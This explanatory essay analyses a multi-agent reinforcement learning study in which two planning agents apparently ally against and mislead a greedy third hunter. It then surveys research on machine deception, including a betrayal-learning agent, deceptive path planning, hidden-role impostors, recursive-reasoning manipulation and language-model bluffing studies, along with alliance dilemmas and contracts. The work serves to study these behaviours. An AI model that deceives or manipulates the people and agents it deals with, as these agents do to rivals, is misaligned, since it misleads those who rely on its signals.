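Hunters can share a square, so the two weak ones, B and G, can't keep the greedy one, Y, from a stag by standing on its square. They could refuse to hunt until Y leaves, but even a three-way split gives each of them 2 points, while a hare gives only 1. Refusing makes sense only if they expect to be able to hunt without Y later.

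B and G need to arrive at least one step ahead of Y. They can then hunt while he is still stepping onto the square, so he gets nothing. Since everyone moves at the same speed, they can gain that step only if Y wastes a move. Suppose all three are equally far from a stag. If Y steps the wrong way while B and G step towards it, they are two steps ahead of him.

Huang and colleagues also changed when the game ends. Their usual game with two stags ends five steps after the first successful hunt, even if the catch is only a hare, so Y could have caught a hare and left B and G with five steps to finish. The alliance version always runs for the full 30 steps.

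### How HOP chooses a move

At each step, HOP estimates the other hunters' goals, predicts how they will move, and searches for a good response. The International Conference on Machine Learning also lists the work under an earlier title, *Planning with Theory of Mind for Few-Shot Adaptation in Mixed-motive Environments*, and calls the algorithm PToM. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean working out what others want and believe from what they do.

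HOP needs its designers to list the possible goals in advance. The stag hunt has two, hunting stags and hunting hares. Hunter $i$ keeps a belief $b_{ij}(g_j)$ about every other hunter $j$, which is the probability that $j$ is pursuing goal $g_j$. During game number $K$, after seeing what $j$ did at step $t$, hunter $i$ updates this belief using Bayes' rule:

$$b_{ij}^{K,t+1}(g_j) = \frac{1}{Z_1}\, b_{ij}^{K,t}(g_j)\, \mathrm{Pr}_i\!\left(a_j^{K,t} \mid s^{K,t}, g_j\right).$$

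The last term is the probability $i$ assigns to a hunter with goal $g_j$ taking action $a_j^{K,t}$ in state $s^{K,t}$. Dividing by $Z_1$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose B is 90 per cent sure that G is after a stag, and G steps towards a hare. If a stag hunter would make that move 10 per cent of the time and a hare hunter 60 per cent of the time, B's confidence drops to 60 per cent. A second such step takes it to 20 per cent, and a third to 4 per cent.

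When a new game starts, nobody has moved yet, so HOP begins with a prior based on earlier games:

$$b_{ij}^{K,0}(g_j) = \frac{1}{Z_2}\left[\alpha\, b_{ij}^{K-1,0}(g_j) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{1}\!\left(g_j^{K-1} = g_j\right)\right].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if $j$ pursued that goal in the previous game and 0 otherwise, and $Z_2$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight $\alpha$ determines how slowly the prior changes. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.99 in training and 0.95 when HOP played with unfamiliar partners. If a partner switched permanently from stags to hares, HOP's prior for "stag" would take about 69 games to halve with $\alpha = 0.99$ and about 14 with $\alpha = 0.95$.

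HOP uses a neural network to estimate how likely a hunter is to make each move, given the position and whether the hunter is after a stag or a hare. It trains the network on the positions, moves and goals from past games.

HOP then plans its own move with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that game-playing programs such as AlphaZero also use. The search simulates possible sequences of moves and spends more time on the promising ones. A second neural network estimates which moves are worth trying and how good each position is.

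B can't be certain what the others are after. HOP therefore draws a goal for each of them at random, using B's beliefs as the odds, and runs a search of 200 iterations with those goals fixed. In the stag hunt it does this eight times. If B is 75 per cent sure that G is after a stag, G will be a stag hunter in about six of the eight searches. HOP averages the value of each action $a$ over the $N_s = 8$ searches:

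$$Q_{\text{avg}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{l=1}^{N_s} Q_l\!\left(s,a,\mathbf{g}_{-i}^{\,l}\right),$$

where $\mathbf{g}_{-i}^{\,l}$ is the set of goals drawn for search $l$. In each search, then, G is either a stag hunter or a hare hunter. A related planner in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System* (2025) averages over the other agents' possible policies inside the search instead.

Finally, HOP picks an action at random, but with strong odds in favour of the better ones:

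$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q_{\text{avg}}(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q_{\text{avg}}(s,a')\right)}.$$

HOP is about 7 times as likely to choose an action as to choose one worth a point less when $\beta = 2$, the training setting, and about 148 times as likely when $\beta = 5$, the setting for unfamiliar partners. Huang and colleagues call $Q_{\text{avg}}$ an average, but their published formula doesn't divide by $N_s$. If their program also left out this division, HOP would be far less random than these figures suggest.

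With only eight samples, HOP can choose the worse action by chance. Suppose B's belief puts the chance that G will come to the stag at 40 per cent. Going there is then worth 2 points on average, twice as much as a hare. But about 11 per cent of the time, G will be a stag hunter in at most one of the eight samples, and the hare will look better. Huang and colleagues work out that, in a two-player game, such errors in effect change HOP's choice only if they push the estimated probability past the point where the other action becomes better, which is 20 per cent in this example. HOP draws new samples at every step, so B can still switch to the stag if it hasn't caught the hare yet.

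### What happened on the grid

Y starts between the two weak hunters, B and G. They would get 5 points each if they caught a stag without him, but at most 2.5 each with him, so each needs to get past him to reach the other.

In the first few steps, B and G move towards each other. Y does best with one partner and next best with two, so Y moves towards them as well. Once B and G are close together, they step back and forth, and at about step 3 Y goes the wrong way. The screenshots at steps 4 and 6 show B and G leaving Y behind and heading for the nearest stag. Getting away from Y would be worth a delay of well over six steps.

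Huang and colleagues describe the back-and-forth movement as an attempt to mislead Y, though it could have another cause. They also say Y guessed wrong about where B and G would go. But in the stag hunt, HOP's list has only two goals, and neither specifies a particular stag or partner. All three hunters want a stag, so Y could identify both of the others' goals correctly and still go the wrong way. If Y guessed at all, the guess came from the network that predicts individual moves. The list may not have helped B and G much either, because "hunting stags" describes Y as well as it describes each of them.

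Goal inference probably mattered more in the case with four equal hunters, where one hunter leaves two partners and crosses the map to help the fourth. Huang and colleagues call this "self-organized cooperation". The fourth hunter starts next to a hare. A hare hunter would probably take it at once, so each step he leaves it alone is good evidence that he is hunting a stag.

The two remaining hunters don't try to stop the third from leaving, because they also get more meat when it goes. In the greedy game, however, Y benefits from keeping a partner and loses most of its reward if B and G get away.

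### What did the experiments measure?

Huang and colleagues tested HOP much more thoroughly in games where every hunter has an equal share. They placed one HOP agent with three partners that used a different method, let them play for 2,400 steps, and recorded the HOP agent's average reward over the last 600. They scaled the results so that 1 is the reward of an agent that had practised extensively with those partners, and 0 is the worst result among the other algorithms and a random player.

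In the hunt, cooperators always go for the nearest stag and defectors for the nearest hare. In the snowdrift game, cooperators clear the nearest drift and defectors never clear any.

| Game | HOP with cooperators | Best other algorithm | HOP with defectors | Best other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt with one stag | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Hunt with two stags | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
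| Snowdrift | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Counting ties within the margin of error, HOP was the best algorithm with all six kinds of partner in the two-stag hunt, and with five of the six in each of the other games. It scored low with defectors in the one-stag hunt because nobody else would help with a stag. The best response was to catch hares, and the extensively practised agent averaged only 0.93 points. A3C, a standard reinforcement learner, had mostly learned to hunt hares already and scored 1.00, while HOP had learned to hunt stags and had to switch to hares.

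These defectors hunt only hares, so they are no help in catching a stag, but unlike Y, they don't take a larger share of one. A score against them therefore measures how well HOP stops waiting for partners who won't help, not how well it avoids one who joins the hunt and takes most of the meat.

To find out which parts of HOP mattered, Huang and colleagues removed them one at a time in the two-stag hunt. One version began every game with no beliefs about the others' goals. Another didn't update its beliefs during a game. The last did without goals and used a neural network to predict the others' moves directly.

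| Partners | Full HOP | No prior from earlier games | No updating during a game | No goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA (learners that anticipate how others will learn) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| A3C | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Prosocial A3C (trained on the group's average reward) | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Random players | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Cooperators | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
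| Defectors | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.31 |

The results show most clearly that goals help with unfamiliar learners. Without goals, HOP's score fell by 0.14 with both kinds of A3C partner, several times the standard error. The evidence for the separate belief updates is weaker. HOP scored 0.13 lower with random players when it didn't update its beliefs during a game, but the two scores had standard errors of 0.07 and 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance.

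The alliance, however, formed among hunters who all ran HOP. When Huang and colleagues trained four copies of each version together, HOP did about as well with either of its two belief updates missing (0.97) as it did in full (0.98), and the version without goals scored 0.94. Huang and colleagues suggest that the alliance shows the value of inferring others' goals and adapting to them quickly. That may be right, but they didn't test the stripped-down versions in the game with the greedy hunter, and their other results give no strong reason to think those versions would fail to form the alliance.

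### What do the screenshots leave open?

One successful escape shows that B and G can ally against Y, but not how often they do. Huang and colleagues ran ten independent trials for their main results, but they don't report how many they ran for the alliance or how they chose the game in the screenshots. They also don't show what any other algorithm does from the same starting positions.

The experiment included only one level of greed, so it is hard to tell whether greed caused the exclusion. Even if Y's share had been equal, some pair would still have had a reason to leave the third agent behind, and that pair might sometimes have been B and G. This is less likely because Y started between the other two, so a fair Y would have been the nearest partner for both. There was no comparison with equal shares, which would settle the matter.

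It is also unclear how the hunters came to avoid Y, because Huang and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the hunters after changing the shares. If they did, B and G may have learned to go around Y over many games before the one in the screenshots. Otherwise, B and G must have worked out how to do so during the game. HOP could do this because its search simulates the game and can use the new shares once the simulation includes them. But the network that evaluates positions would still rely on what it learned under equal shares, which could make the search less accurate. An alliance without retraining would be more impressive, because it would mean that HOP agents can respond to an unfair partner they have never met.

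The researchers assigned Y his greedy share rather than letting him choose it, so B and G don't have to notice any unfair behaviour if they already know from the simulation how much they would lose by hunting with him. It would be harder for agents to discover a partner's greed from experience, and the screenshots don't show whether HOP could do it.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the alliance, and HOP's code does not seem to be public. Some recent experiments share parts of its set-up. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), an agent can meet a partner in a corner of a grid for a reward of 1 or 0, depending on the agent and the corner, or go to the centre alone for 0.2. There are only two agents, so neither can leave the other for a better partner. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives some agents half the usual reward for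 collecting coins or apples and others one and a half times the usual reward. This is the same three-to-one ratio as between Y and his partners, but the favoured agents' extra reward does not come out of anyone else's share. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of modelling opponents, partly in a two-agent foraging game, but HOP is not one of them.

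### How could researchers test for the alliance?

The simplest test is to run the same hunt many times with different weights on Y's greed. B has no reason to prefer G at a weight of 1, but as the weight rises, B and G should hunt together without Y more often.

HOP's decision rule gives a rough idea of how quickly this should happen. Suppose B makes a single choice between G and Y, who are equally close and reliable. With $\beta = 2$, B would choose G 50 per cent of the time when Y's weight is 1, 62 per cent at 1.1, 88 per cent at 1.5, 97 per cent at 2 and 99 per cent at 3. If HOP adds up its eight searches instead of averaging them, the figure at 1.1 is 98 per cent. Real hunts would match these figures less closely, since B makes many small decisions and G has to cooperate, but greed is not the cause if the alliance is just as common at a weight of 1 as at 3.

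The researchers should test both the published starting positions, with Y between the other two, and random ones. They should also make each hunter the greedy one in turn. Otherwise, B and G might end up together because of where they started or because of a quirk in one hunter's training.

An experiment could separate planning from habit by training one group of hunters with equal shares before they meet a greedy Y, and another group with a greedy Y from the beginning. It could also swap the roles partway through, making G greedy and Y fair. B should soon switch to Y if he is planning with the new shares, but he may take much longer if he has only learned to avoid the yellow hunter. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) uses a similar method with twelve agents whose rewards divide them into three groups. After 10,000 of 25,000 games, two agents trade groups, and the agents have to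 learn to coordinate with new partners.

The test should include a few other algorithms alongside the stripped-down versions of HOP, which would show whether the alliance needs beliefs about goals. A3C would show whether ordinary trial and error is enough. Prosocial A3C agents maximize only the group's total reward, which is the same whichever pair takes the stag, so Y's greed should make no difference to them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes another good candidate, sequence models trained against a wide variety of other players. These models, from the family that includes language models, learned to adjust to a new player during a game without built-in assumptions about how that player learns.

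Another check is to make Y useful. B should start to prefer Y once Y's help more than doubles the value of a stag. If an alliance survived well above that point, its members would be giving up meat to maintain it, and the payoffs could no longer explain it.

The main measure is how often B and G kill a stag without Y. It misses games in which they try to get away from Y and fail, which matter for judging whether they were trying to ally. *Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) offers one way to identify such attempts, by inferring who is on whose side from how agents move.

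The researchers should also report each training run separately, as *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) does, because very different results can have the same average. An alliance rate of 50 per cent could mean that B and G escape in half the games of every run, or in every game of half the runs and none of the others. With ten runs and 200 test games in each, the standard error of a single run's rate would be at most 3.5 percentage points, small enough to tell these two cases apart.

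## Did the two agents deceive the third?

B and G may have deceived Y in the sense that their movements fooled him and they gained by it. They almost certainly did not try to make him believe something false, because HOP cannot represent what Y believes about them.

### Two standards

Functional deception is behaviour that causes another agent to make a false prediction and benefits the agent doing it, regardless of what goes on inside that agent. Pittaras (2022), in *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal*, trained an agent whose behaviour seems to fit this definition. Two agents, Alice and Bob, look for food on separate grids of five squares. Neither can see its own grid, but each can see the other's and send a message about where the food is. Bob always tells the truth. If Alice sends Bob to an empty square, the food he missed may turn up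 on Alice's grid in a later round.

Alice learned by trial and error, with no built-in model of Bob's beliefs. Over 100,000 training steps, her messages became less honest, and she earned more per step than Bob. Hunger also garbles messages in this game, so Pittaras counted a message as a betrayal only if it was wrong before the garbling. But Bob was easy to deceive because he never learned to distrust Alice.

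Intentional deception also requires the deceiver to represent the other agent's belief and aim to make it false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to the psychologist Heinz Wimmer and his colleagues, who treated the victim's wrong belief as a sub-goal in the deceiver's plan. Someone who points a burglar to the wrong room wants the burglar to believe the valuables are there. *AVCORP* (2026) gives a similar definition, which places the deceiver one level of reasoning above the target.

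Even an accident can meet the functional standard, as when a footballer stumbles and sends a defender the wrong way. The evidence of deception is stronger if an agent keeps making the same move because it works.

### What can HOP plan?

HOP's design prevents it from meeting the intentional standard. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it models what the other agents think, but not what they think about it. In the stag hunt, it models only whether each of the others is after a stag or a hare. B can believe that Y wants a stag, but cannot represent that Y expects B to go left.

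HOP could still find misleading moves, because its search simulates how Y will respond to each position. If B's network predicts that Y will follow B to the left, the search can find that a step left draws Y away and opens a path to the right. B needs to predict what Y will do but doesn't need to know why. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box manipulation, in which a deceiver learns how the victim's actions depend on what the victim sees and then exploits the pattern.

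The search limits what kind of trick B can find. In each simulation, Y's next move depends only on the agents' current positions and a fixed goal. If B steps left and back again while the others stay put, the simulated Y behaves as it would have if B had not moved. B therefore cannot plan to build up a false impression over several moves, and a feint helps in B's simulations only if it draws Y out of position. B also cannot agree on a feint with G, and can only predict that G will take advantage of one.

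It is less clear whether B and G deceived Y by the functional standard. Y went the wrong way, and B and G benefited. But the hunters choose their moves simultaneously and with some randomness, so Y could have gone the wrong way without being misled. Nobody has shown that the back-and-forth movement caused Y to make a false prediction.

### How one step can mislead

A toy example shows how a feint could work on an observer who, unlike HOP, has beliefs about destinations. The numbers are invented. The observer thinks that B is equally likely to be heading for a stag on the left or one on the right. A step towards either stag is four times as likely if B is heading for it. When B steps left, the observer's belief in the left stag rises to

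$$\frac{0.5 \times 4}{0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.8.$$

When B steps back, the same calculation in reverse returns it to 0.5.

The false belief lasts only one step, but that can be enough. If Y waits during B's first step and then moves left while B steps back, Y ends up one step further than B from the right-hand stag, which is all the lead B needs. The trick would fail against an observer who expects feints so often that he considers a step left equally likely whichever stag B wants, because his belief would stay at 0.5.

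A step out and back delays the reward by two steps, which reduces the value of 5 points to about 4.5 at HOP's discount factor. B can lose 13 steps, enough for six such feints, before an immediate hunt with Y alone becomes the better choice.

B must also allow for failure. Suppose B makes one feint, which succeeds with probability $p$, and all three hunters share the stag for 2 points each if it fails. This beats an immediate 2.5 points when

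$$0.95^2\,[5p + 2(1-p)] > 2.5,$$

or when $p$ is above about 26 per cent. If the alternative is an immediate three-way hunt, the feint needs to work only about 7 per cent of the time. At these prices, even a clumsy attempt to lose Y can be worthwhile.

### Was it a feint at all?

B and G may only have been dodging Y, which benefits them even if Y never predicts anything about them. They would then have been responding to where Y was, without trying to influence where Y went next.

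B and G may also have been wavering without trying to deceive anyone. HOP's choices are partly random, and an agent that found left and right equally good would have a 75 per cent chance of reversing direction at least once in three moves. B and G were also trying to meet while each predicted the other's next move, which can make both switch direction repeatedly, as when two people try to pass in a corridor.

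Researchers could separate these explanations by changing what Y does. In one version of the hunt they would remove him, and in another they would make him follow a fixed route whatever B and G did. B and G would need enough practice to learn that he no longer reacts. Each explanation then predicts something different about whether they keep stepping back and forth:

| Explanation | No Y | Y follows a fixed route | Y reacts to B and G |
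|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dodging | No | Yes | Yes |
| Feinting | No | No | Yes |

The causes could also be mixed, in which case the movement would become less common from right to left across the table without disappearing.

Researchers could also use HOP's internal records to check whether Y's predictions got worse once the back-and-forth movement began, since Y assigns a probability to each move B might make. Another test would be to change the simulated Y in B's search but not the real Y. If stepping back lost its value when the simulated Y stopped following B, then B was choosing that step because of its expected effect on Y.

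Studies of language-model agents draw similar distinctions. *Readable Minds* (2026) separates poker bluffs that an agent makes regardless of its opponent from those it makes because it expects this particular opponent to fold. *Evolving Deception* (2026) uses agents' written reflections to tell deliberate lies from mistakes. HOP writes no reflections, but its search estimates the value of each move.

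Even this evidence could establish only functional deception. Testing for intentional deception would require a different agent, one that keeps an estimate of what Y believes. Researchers could then change only that estimate and see whether the agent moved differently.

### Hiding a destination

Deceptive path planning is the problem of reaching a destination without revealing it too early. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, imagine a convoy taking a VIP to one of five places while an observer waits to send an assassin. The convoy can hide its true destination by taking a route that could lead to several of the places, which they call dissimulation, or suggest a false one by driving towards it, which they call simulation.

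Their observer assumes that agents take sensible routes, and asks how much closer the agent has come to each destination. For a start $s$, a current position $n$ and a possible goal $g$, the observer calculates

$$d(n,g) - d(s,g),$$

where $d$ is the length of the shortest route. The lower the result, the likelier the goal. If B started 10 steps from each of two stags and is now 8 from the left one and 10 from the right one, the results are −2 and 0, so the left stag is likelier. Only the current position counts, not the path B took to reach it. An agent that returns to its starting point therefore resets the odds, as B did in the toy example.

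An agent cannot hide its destination all the way. Masters and Sardina show that, with one false goal, the true one becomes the likeliest once the agent is closer to it than

$$\beta = \frac{c + a - b}{2},$$

where $a$ is the distance from the start to the true goal, $b$ the distance from the start to the false one, and $c$ the distance between the two. If two stags are each 10 steps from B and 4 steps from each other, B can keep this observer unsure until it is 2 steps from the stag it wants.

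In tests on 50 route-finding problems with maps from video games, going to a false destination first made routes 74 per cent longer than direct ones on average. The best ambiguous routes were only 15 per cent longer and were just as good at keeping the true destination from standing out until the last possible moment. B and G may likewise not need to convince Y that they want a particular stag, since he will sometimes go the wrong way if he is merely unsure.

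Ambiguous movement is not enough to show deception, because an agent can be hard to read without trying to be. No one designed the direct routes to mislead, but when the agent had gone a tenth of the way to the point where its destination had to become obvious, 78 per cent of these routes still left some false destination at least as likely as the true one.

Masters and Sardina's naive observer never expects a trick. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses an observer that learns. After each game, it sees the whole path and the true destination, and updates its predictions. Earlier methods became much less deceptive against this observer. Letting the agent adjust after every game helped, but the agent was always responding to what the observer had already learned. Cao and colleagues therefore trained their agent to anticipate how the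 observer would learn, and it remained much more deceptive over repeated games.

Y also learns, because HOP trains Y's prediction network on past games. A feint that works in one game may fail after Y has encountered it many times. B's network keeps learning about Y as well, but HOP doesn't predict how Y's predictions will change. The published screenshots cover a single game, so they don't show whether the feint would keep working.

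### When there is a secret to keep

It is hard to say what false belief Y could have held in the hunt. In games with hidden roles, players can hold a definite false belief about who has which role. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2022) presents a grid-world game of this kind, in which four crewmates collect fuel for their ship while a fifth player, the impostor, tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. The impostor knows everyone's role, but the crewmates know only their own. From time to time, the players stop to vote on whom to send to jail. They can see and react to one another's votes, but have no other way to communicate.

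The impostor earns no reward for hiding its role, but it has a reason to behave like a crewmate because the crewmates win if they vote it out. Kopparapu and colleagues trained the players together in ten runs. In five runs, the impostor came to win by freezing crewmates. The crewmates came to win in the other five, three by voting out the impostor and two mainly by collecting fuel.

These players had extra help during training, including practice at predicting who the impostor was. When Kopparapu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a standard reinforcement learner, the impostor came to dominate in all ten runs. In the runs that went well for the crew, the crewmates got better early in training at identifying the impostor. By the end of training, crewmates were about equally good at this in all three kinds of run, presumably because the impostors had improved too.

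In one game, the impostor stayed close to a crewmate and tried to freeze it, but missed. The others then voted out the intended victim. Their mistake benefited the impostor, which is enough for functional deception. It is not good evidence of intent, because the two players were so close that the others may not have been able to tell who had fired.

Crewmates could also form partnerships without language. In one kind of run, where the crew won mainly by collecting fuel, they tended to work in two pairs, and partners often voted for the same player. These observations come from only ten test games, and partners who stay together see the same events, so they might vote alike without coordinating.

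### Would deeper reasoning have protected Y?

Alon and colleagues studied what happens when one agent reasons more deeply than another. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver tries to work out what kind of sender it faces, but assumes that the sender isn't reasoning about it. Some senders make random offers, and refusing a random offer is pointless because it won't improve the next one.

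A sender that can simulate the receiver's reasoning starts with a fairly high offer, which makes it look like a random sender, and then offers much less. The receiver still believes the offers are random and goes on accepting them. On average, this sender kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected.

A receiver that reasoned one level deeper could see through this trick, but a still deeper sender could fool it. In this framework, an agent can't reliably understand one that reasons more deeply than itself. Alon and colleagues therefore propose that the receiver check whether the sender's behaviour fits any type it knows, and switch to a defensive strategy if it doesn't, for example by refusing offers although this reduces its own payoff. In their simulations, this led to more equal outcomes and less exploitation, even though the receiver still couldn't work out how the sender was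 fooling it.

Y might benefit from a similar alarm. If he saw B and G reverse direction repeatedly, he could stop trusting his predictions and wait beside the nearest stag. B and G could not then kill that stag without him, although they might go to another. Deeper reasoning would let Y consider that a step might be meant to mislead him. But if B and G could also reason this way, they could choose their steps to influence what he believes. *AI Deception* (2025) notes that the ability to model other minds supports both coordination and manipulation.

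*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested 11 models that process both images and text by placing two agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which contained a reward. The agent that knew which box it was had to guide or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Instructing the first agent to consider the other's beliefs produced no reliable change in the expected direction. Most models failed to give coherent signals, and the second agent often failed to act on the signals it did get. A system with a separate component for tracking others' beliefs succeeded in every condition. The tests left out closed models and any with more than 15 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems.

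### Could a feint confuse the ally?

Agents in Yan and colleagues' experiment either helped a partner or misled a rival, but never did both at once. B has to help G and mislead Y at the same time, because both are watching the same steps. The hunters can't send messages, so any movement that hides B's destination from Y may also hide it from G.

Suppose a feint fools each observer independently with probability $q$. It works only if it fools Y but not G, which happens with probability $q(1-q)$. This is at most 25 per cent, just short of the 26 per cent B needs to prefer a single feint to hunting with Y alone. B and G can do better if G reads B's movements more accurately than Y does, or if they can try again after a failure.

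B and G also don't need to keep their destination secret for long. Once Y has taken a step the wrong way, they can head openly for the nearest stag. G can identify that stag without any signal from B. Y can identify it too, but is already a step behind.

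## Why do learning agents often fail to form alliances, and what helps them?

Learning agents often fail to form alliances that would benefit both sides because an ally is useful only once it has learned to be dependable. Agents that learn together start out unreliable, so each learns to look after itself. They do better when researchers give them enforceable contracts, a procedure for bargaining, or practice with partners whose loyalties vary.

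### Why each ally leaves the work to the other

Hughes and colleagues call this problem an alliance dilemma. One of their examples is a game called Odd One Out, in which three players each choose one of two actions, such as heads or tails. A player who chooses differently from both of the others wins the whole 1-point prize. If all three choose the same action, they split the prize.

Suppose one player stubbornly plays heads every time. If the other two also play heads, all three get a third of a point. If only one of them switches to tails, that player gets the whole point. But if both switch, the stubborn player is the odd one out and gets the whole point. At least one of the two must play heads to prevent this, and each would rather the other did.

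A player whose partner plays heads with probability $p$ expects $p/3$ points from heads and $p$ points from tails, so tails is better whenever $p > 0$. Hughes and colleagues simulated two learners that gradually shifted towards whichever action scored more. Both stopped playing heads and ended up with no points. They would have averaged 0.375 points if each had played heads three quarters of the time, or 0.5 if they had taken turns as the odd one out.

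In a second game, Matching, three players each choose heads or tails. The odd one out loses and the other two split the prize. Against a stubborn player who always plays heads, the two learners get half a point each if both play tails, but a learner who plays tails alone gets nothing. A learner whose partner plays tails earns half a point with either choice, so it gains nothing by cheating. But heads is safer, because it earns more if there is any chance the partner plays heads. The learners gradually shifted to heads and got a third of a point each.

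The two weak hunters also fear that their ally won't come, but waiting is worthwhile for them once the chance that he will is above 20 per cent. Beginners may struggle to reach even that level. A hunter who picks among six actions at random has a one in six chance per step of catching a hare on his square. Two such hunters on a stag's square have only a one in 36 chance of both choosing "hunt" on the same step. A learner therefore tends to catch hares first, which may be why the standard reinforcement learner in Huang and colleagues' hunt mostly settled for them.

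Alliance dilemmas were common among the simplest three-player games. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric games with two actions and a fixed total payoff, and tried 11 fixed strategies for the stubborn player in each. In 54 per cent of the games, at least one strategy created a dilemma for the other two players. Dilemmas arose more often when the stubborn player was more predictable. Their frequency may be quite different in games with more actions, or with a total payoff that players can increase.

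Later work confirms the basic difficulty but suggests that it depends on whether agents learn at the same speed. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) notes that pairs of learners in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma still typically end up defecting when each follows only its own rewards. In a whole population, however, cooperation can emerge if some individuals learn faster than others, even though all of them remain selfish and short-sighted. Hughes and colleagues had already noticed that small differences in learning speed sent players of Odd One Out down very different paths. Studies that use identical learners may therefore overstate how hard it is to form alliances in more varied populations, though the 2026 result doesn't involve an alliance against anyone.

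### What does a contract change?

Hughes and colleagues tested a remedy in Gifting, a toy model of economic competition. Three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player gives one of their original chips to another player or throws it away. When the original chips run out, whoever holds the most received chips wins 1 point, and players who tie for first split the point.

In a three-player game, two players who swap chips beat the third and get half a point each, but a player who accepts a gift and gives nothing back can win alone. A gift on the last turn can only help someone else, so the last player has no reason to make one. The player before therefore can't expect repayment, and the same reasoning extends back to the first turn. If everyone throws their chips away instead, all three draw and get a third of a point each.

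Three ordinary reinforcement learners quickly reached this draw. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one of them with a bot that copied another player's choices. That player learned to give because the bot returned its gifts, and the two shut out the third. An ordinary learner could evidently make use of a dependable ally, but two ordinary learners failed to become dependable allies to each other.

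The researchers next gave the agents a way to sign contracts. At every step, an agent can name a partner, an action it promises to take and an action it wants in return. If two agents make matching offers, the program blocks all their other actions, so both have to keep their promises. The agents learn both what to offer and what to play by trial and error.

When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two consistently drew with each other and left the third with nothing. When all three could sign, they threw away fewer chips, but their rewards fluctuated as they competed for deals. In 50 test games, agents that signed more gifting contracts tended to finish with more chips. Hunters who could negotiate their shares would compete for partners in the same way.

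In a version closer to real contract law, the agents could break their promises. An agent had six steps to do what it had promised and lost 1 point, as much as the whole prize, if it failed. Untrained agents act almost at random, so they often break their contracts and lose the point. Before they have learned to keep a promise, they can learn never to sign a contract.

Hughes and colleagues got around this by sometimes making the agents propose random contracts during training. At first, the agents signed contracts to throw chips away. Later they learned to swap chips, and they formed two-player alliances even in test games without forced proposals. They still gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because they did not always keep their promises. Enforcement helped, but the agents needed practice at keeping agreements before they would make them.

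### Would payments work better than promises?

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, point out that contracts that only commit agents to actions are limited, because an agent will sign one only if the actions leave it better off. For example, in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted river, no selfish agent would sign a contract to do all the cleaning while others ate the apples.

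Their contracts transfer rewards instead. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player loses 1 point if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 3. Under a contract that makes a defector pay a cooperator 1.5 points, a lone defector and a lone cooperator each lose 1.5, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Both players would accept this contract because each loses 1 point less than under mutual defection.

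Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a wide enough choice of such contracts, rational agents will maximise their combined reward in any game where everyone can see everything. But they may not share it fairly. Any agent can veto a contract, so the proposer must leave the others no worse off than they would be without it, but can keep everything else.

In the greedy hunt, this result could help the greedy hunter, Y, rather than the weak hunters, B and G. If the three hunters would otherwise catch a hare each, and the best total is 11 points, then whoever proposes the contract can keep 9 and leave 1 for each of the others. If Y proposes it, he gets more than the 7.5 points he gets from hunting with one partner. A contract that needs everyone's consent also isn't an alliance against Y, so to use contracts against him, B and G need to be able to sign one without him.

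*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the idea of paying for cooperation by combining payments with deep reinforcement learning. It adds small extra payments to discourage agents from deviating when their learned estimates are slightly wrong. In the social dilemmas it studies, fairly small changes to the agents' rewards were enough to produce the best joint result.

Contracts also help agents that can read the terms instead of discovering them by trial and error. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas. The models consistently defected when they played once without any help. The study then compared repeated play, reputations, contracts with payments, and a mediator that chooses actions for the players who delegate to it. Contracts and mediation worked best, while cooperation based on repeated play dropped sharply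 when partners varied. Hughes and colleagues had suggested something like a mediator for grid-worlds, where an agreement about every step would be impractically detailed. However, none of the four dilemmas tests whether two models would exclude a third.

### Can agents learn to bargain over teams?

Ordinary reinforcement learners form teams quite well if the rules let them negotiate and make their agreements binding. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) gave each of five agents a weight and rewarded the first team whose combined weight reached 15. In one version of the game, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a way to split the reward. If every proposed member accepts, the game ends and the others get nothing. If anyone refuses, either another agent gets a turn to propose or the game ends and no one gets anything.

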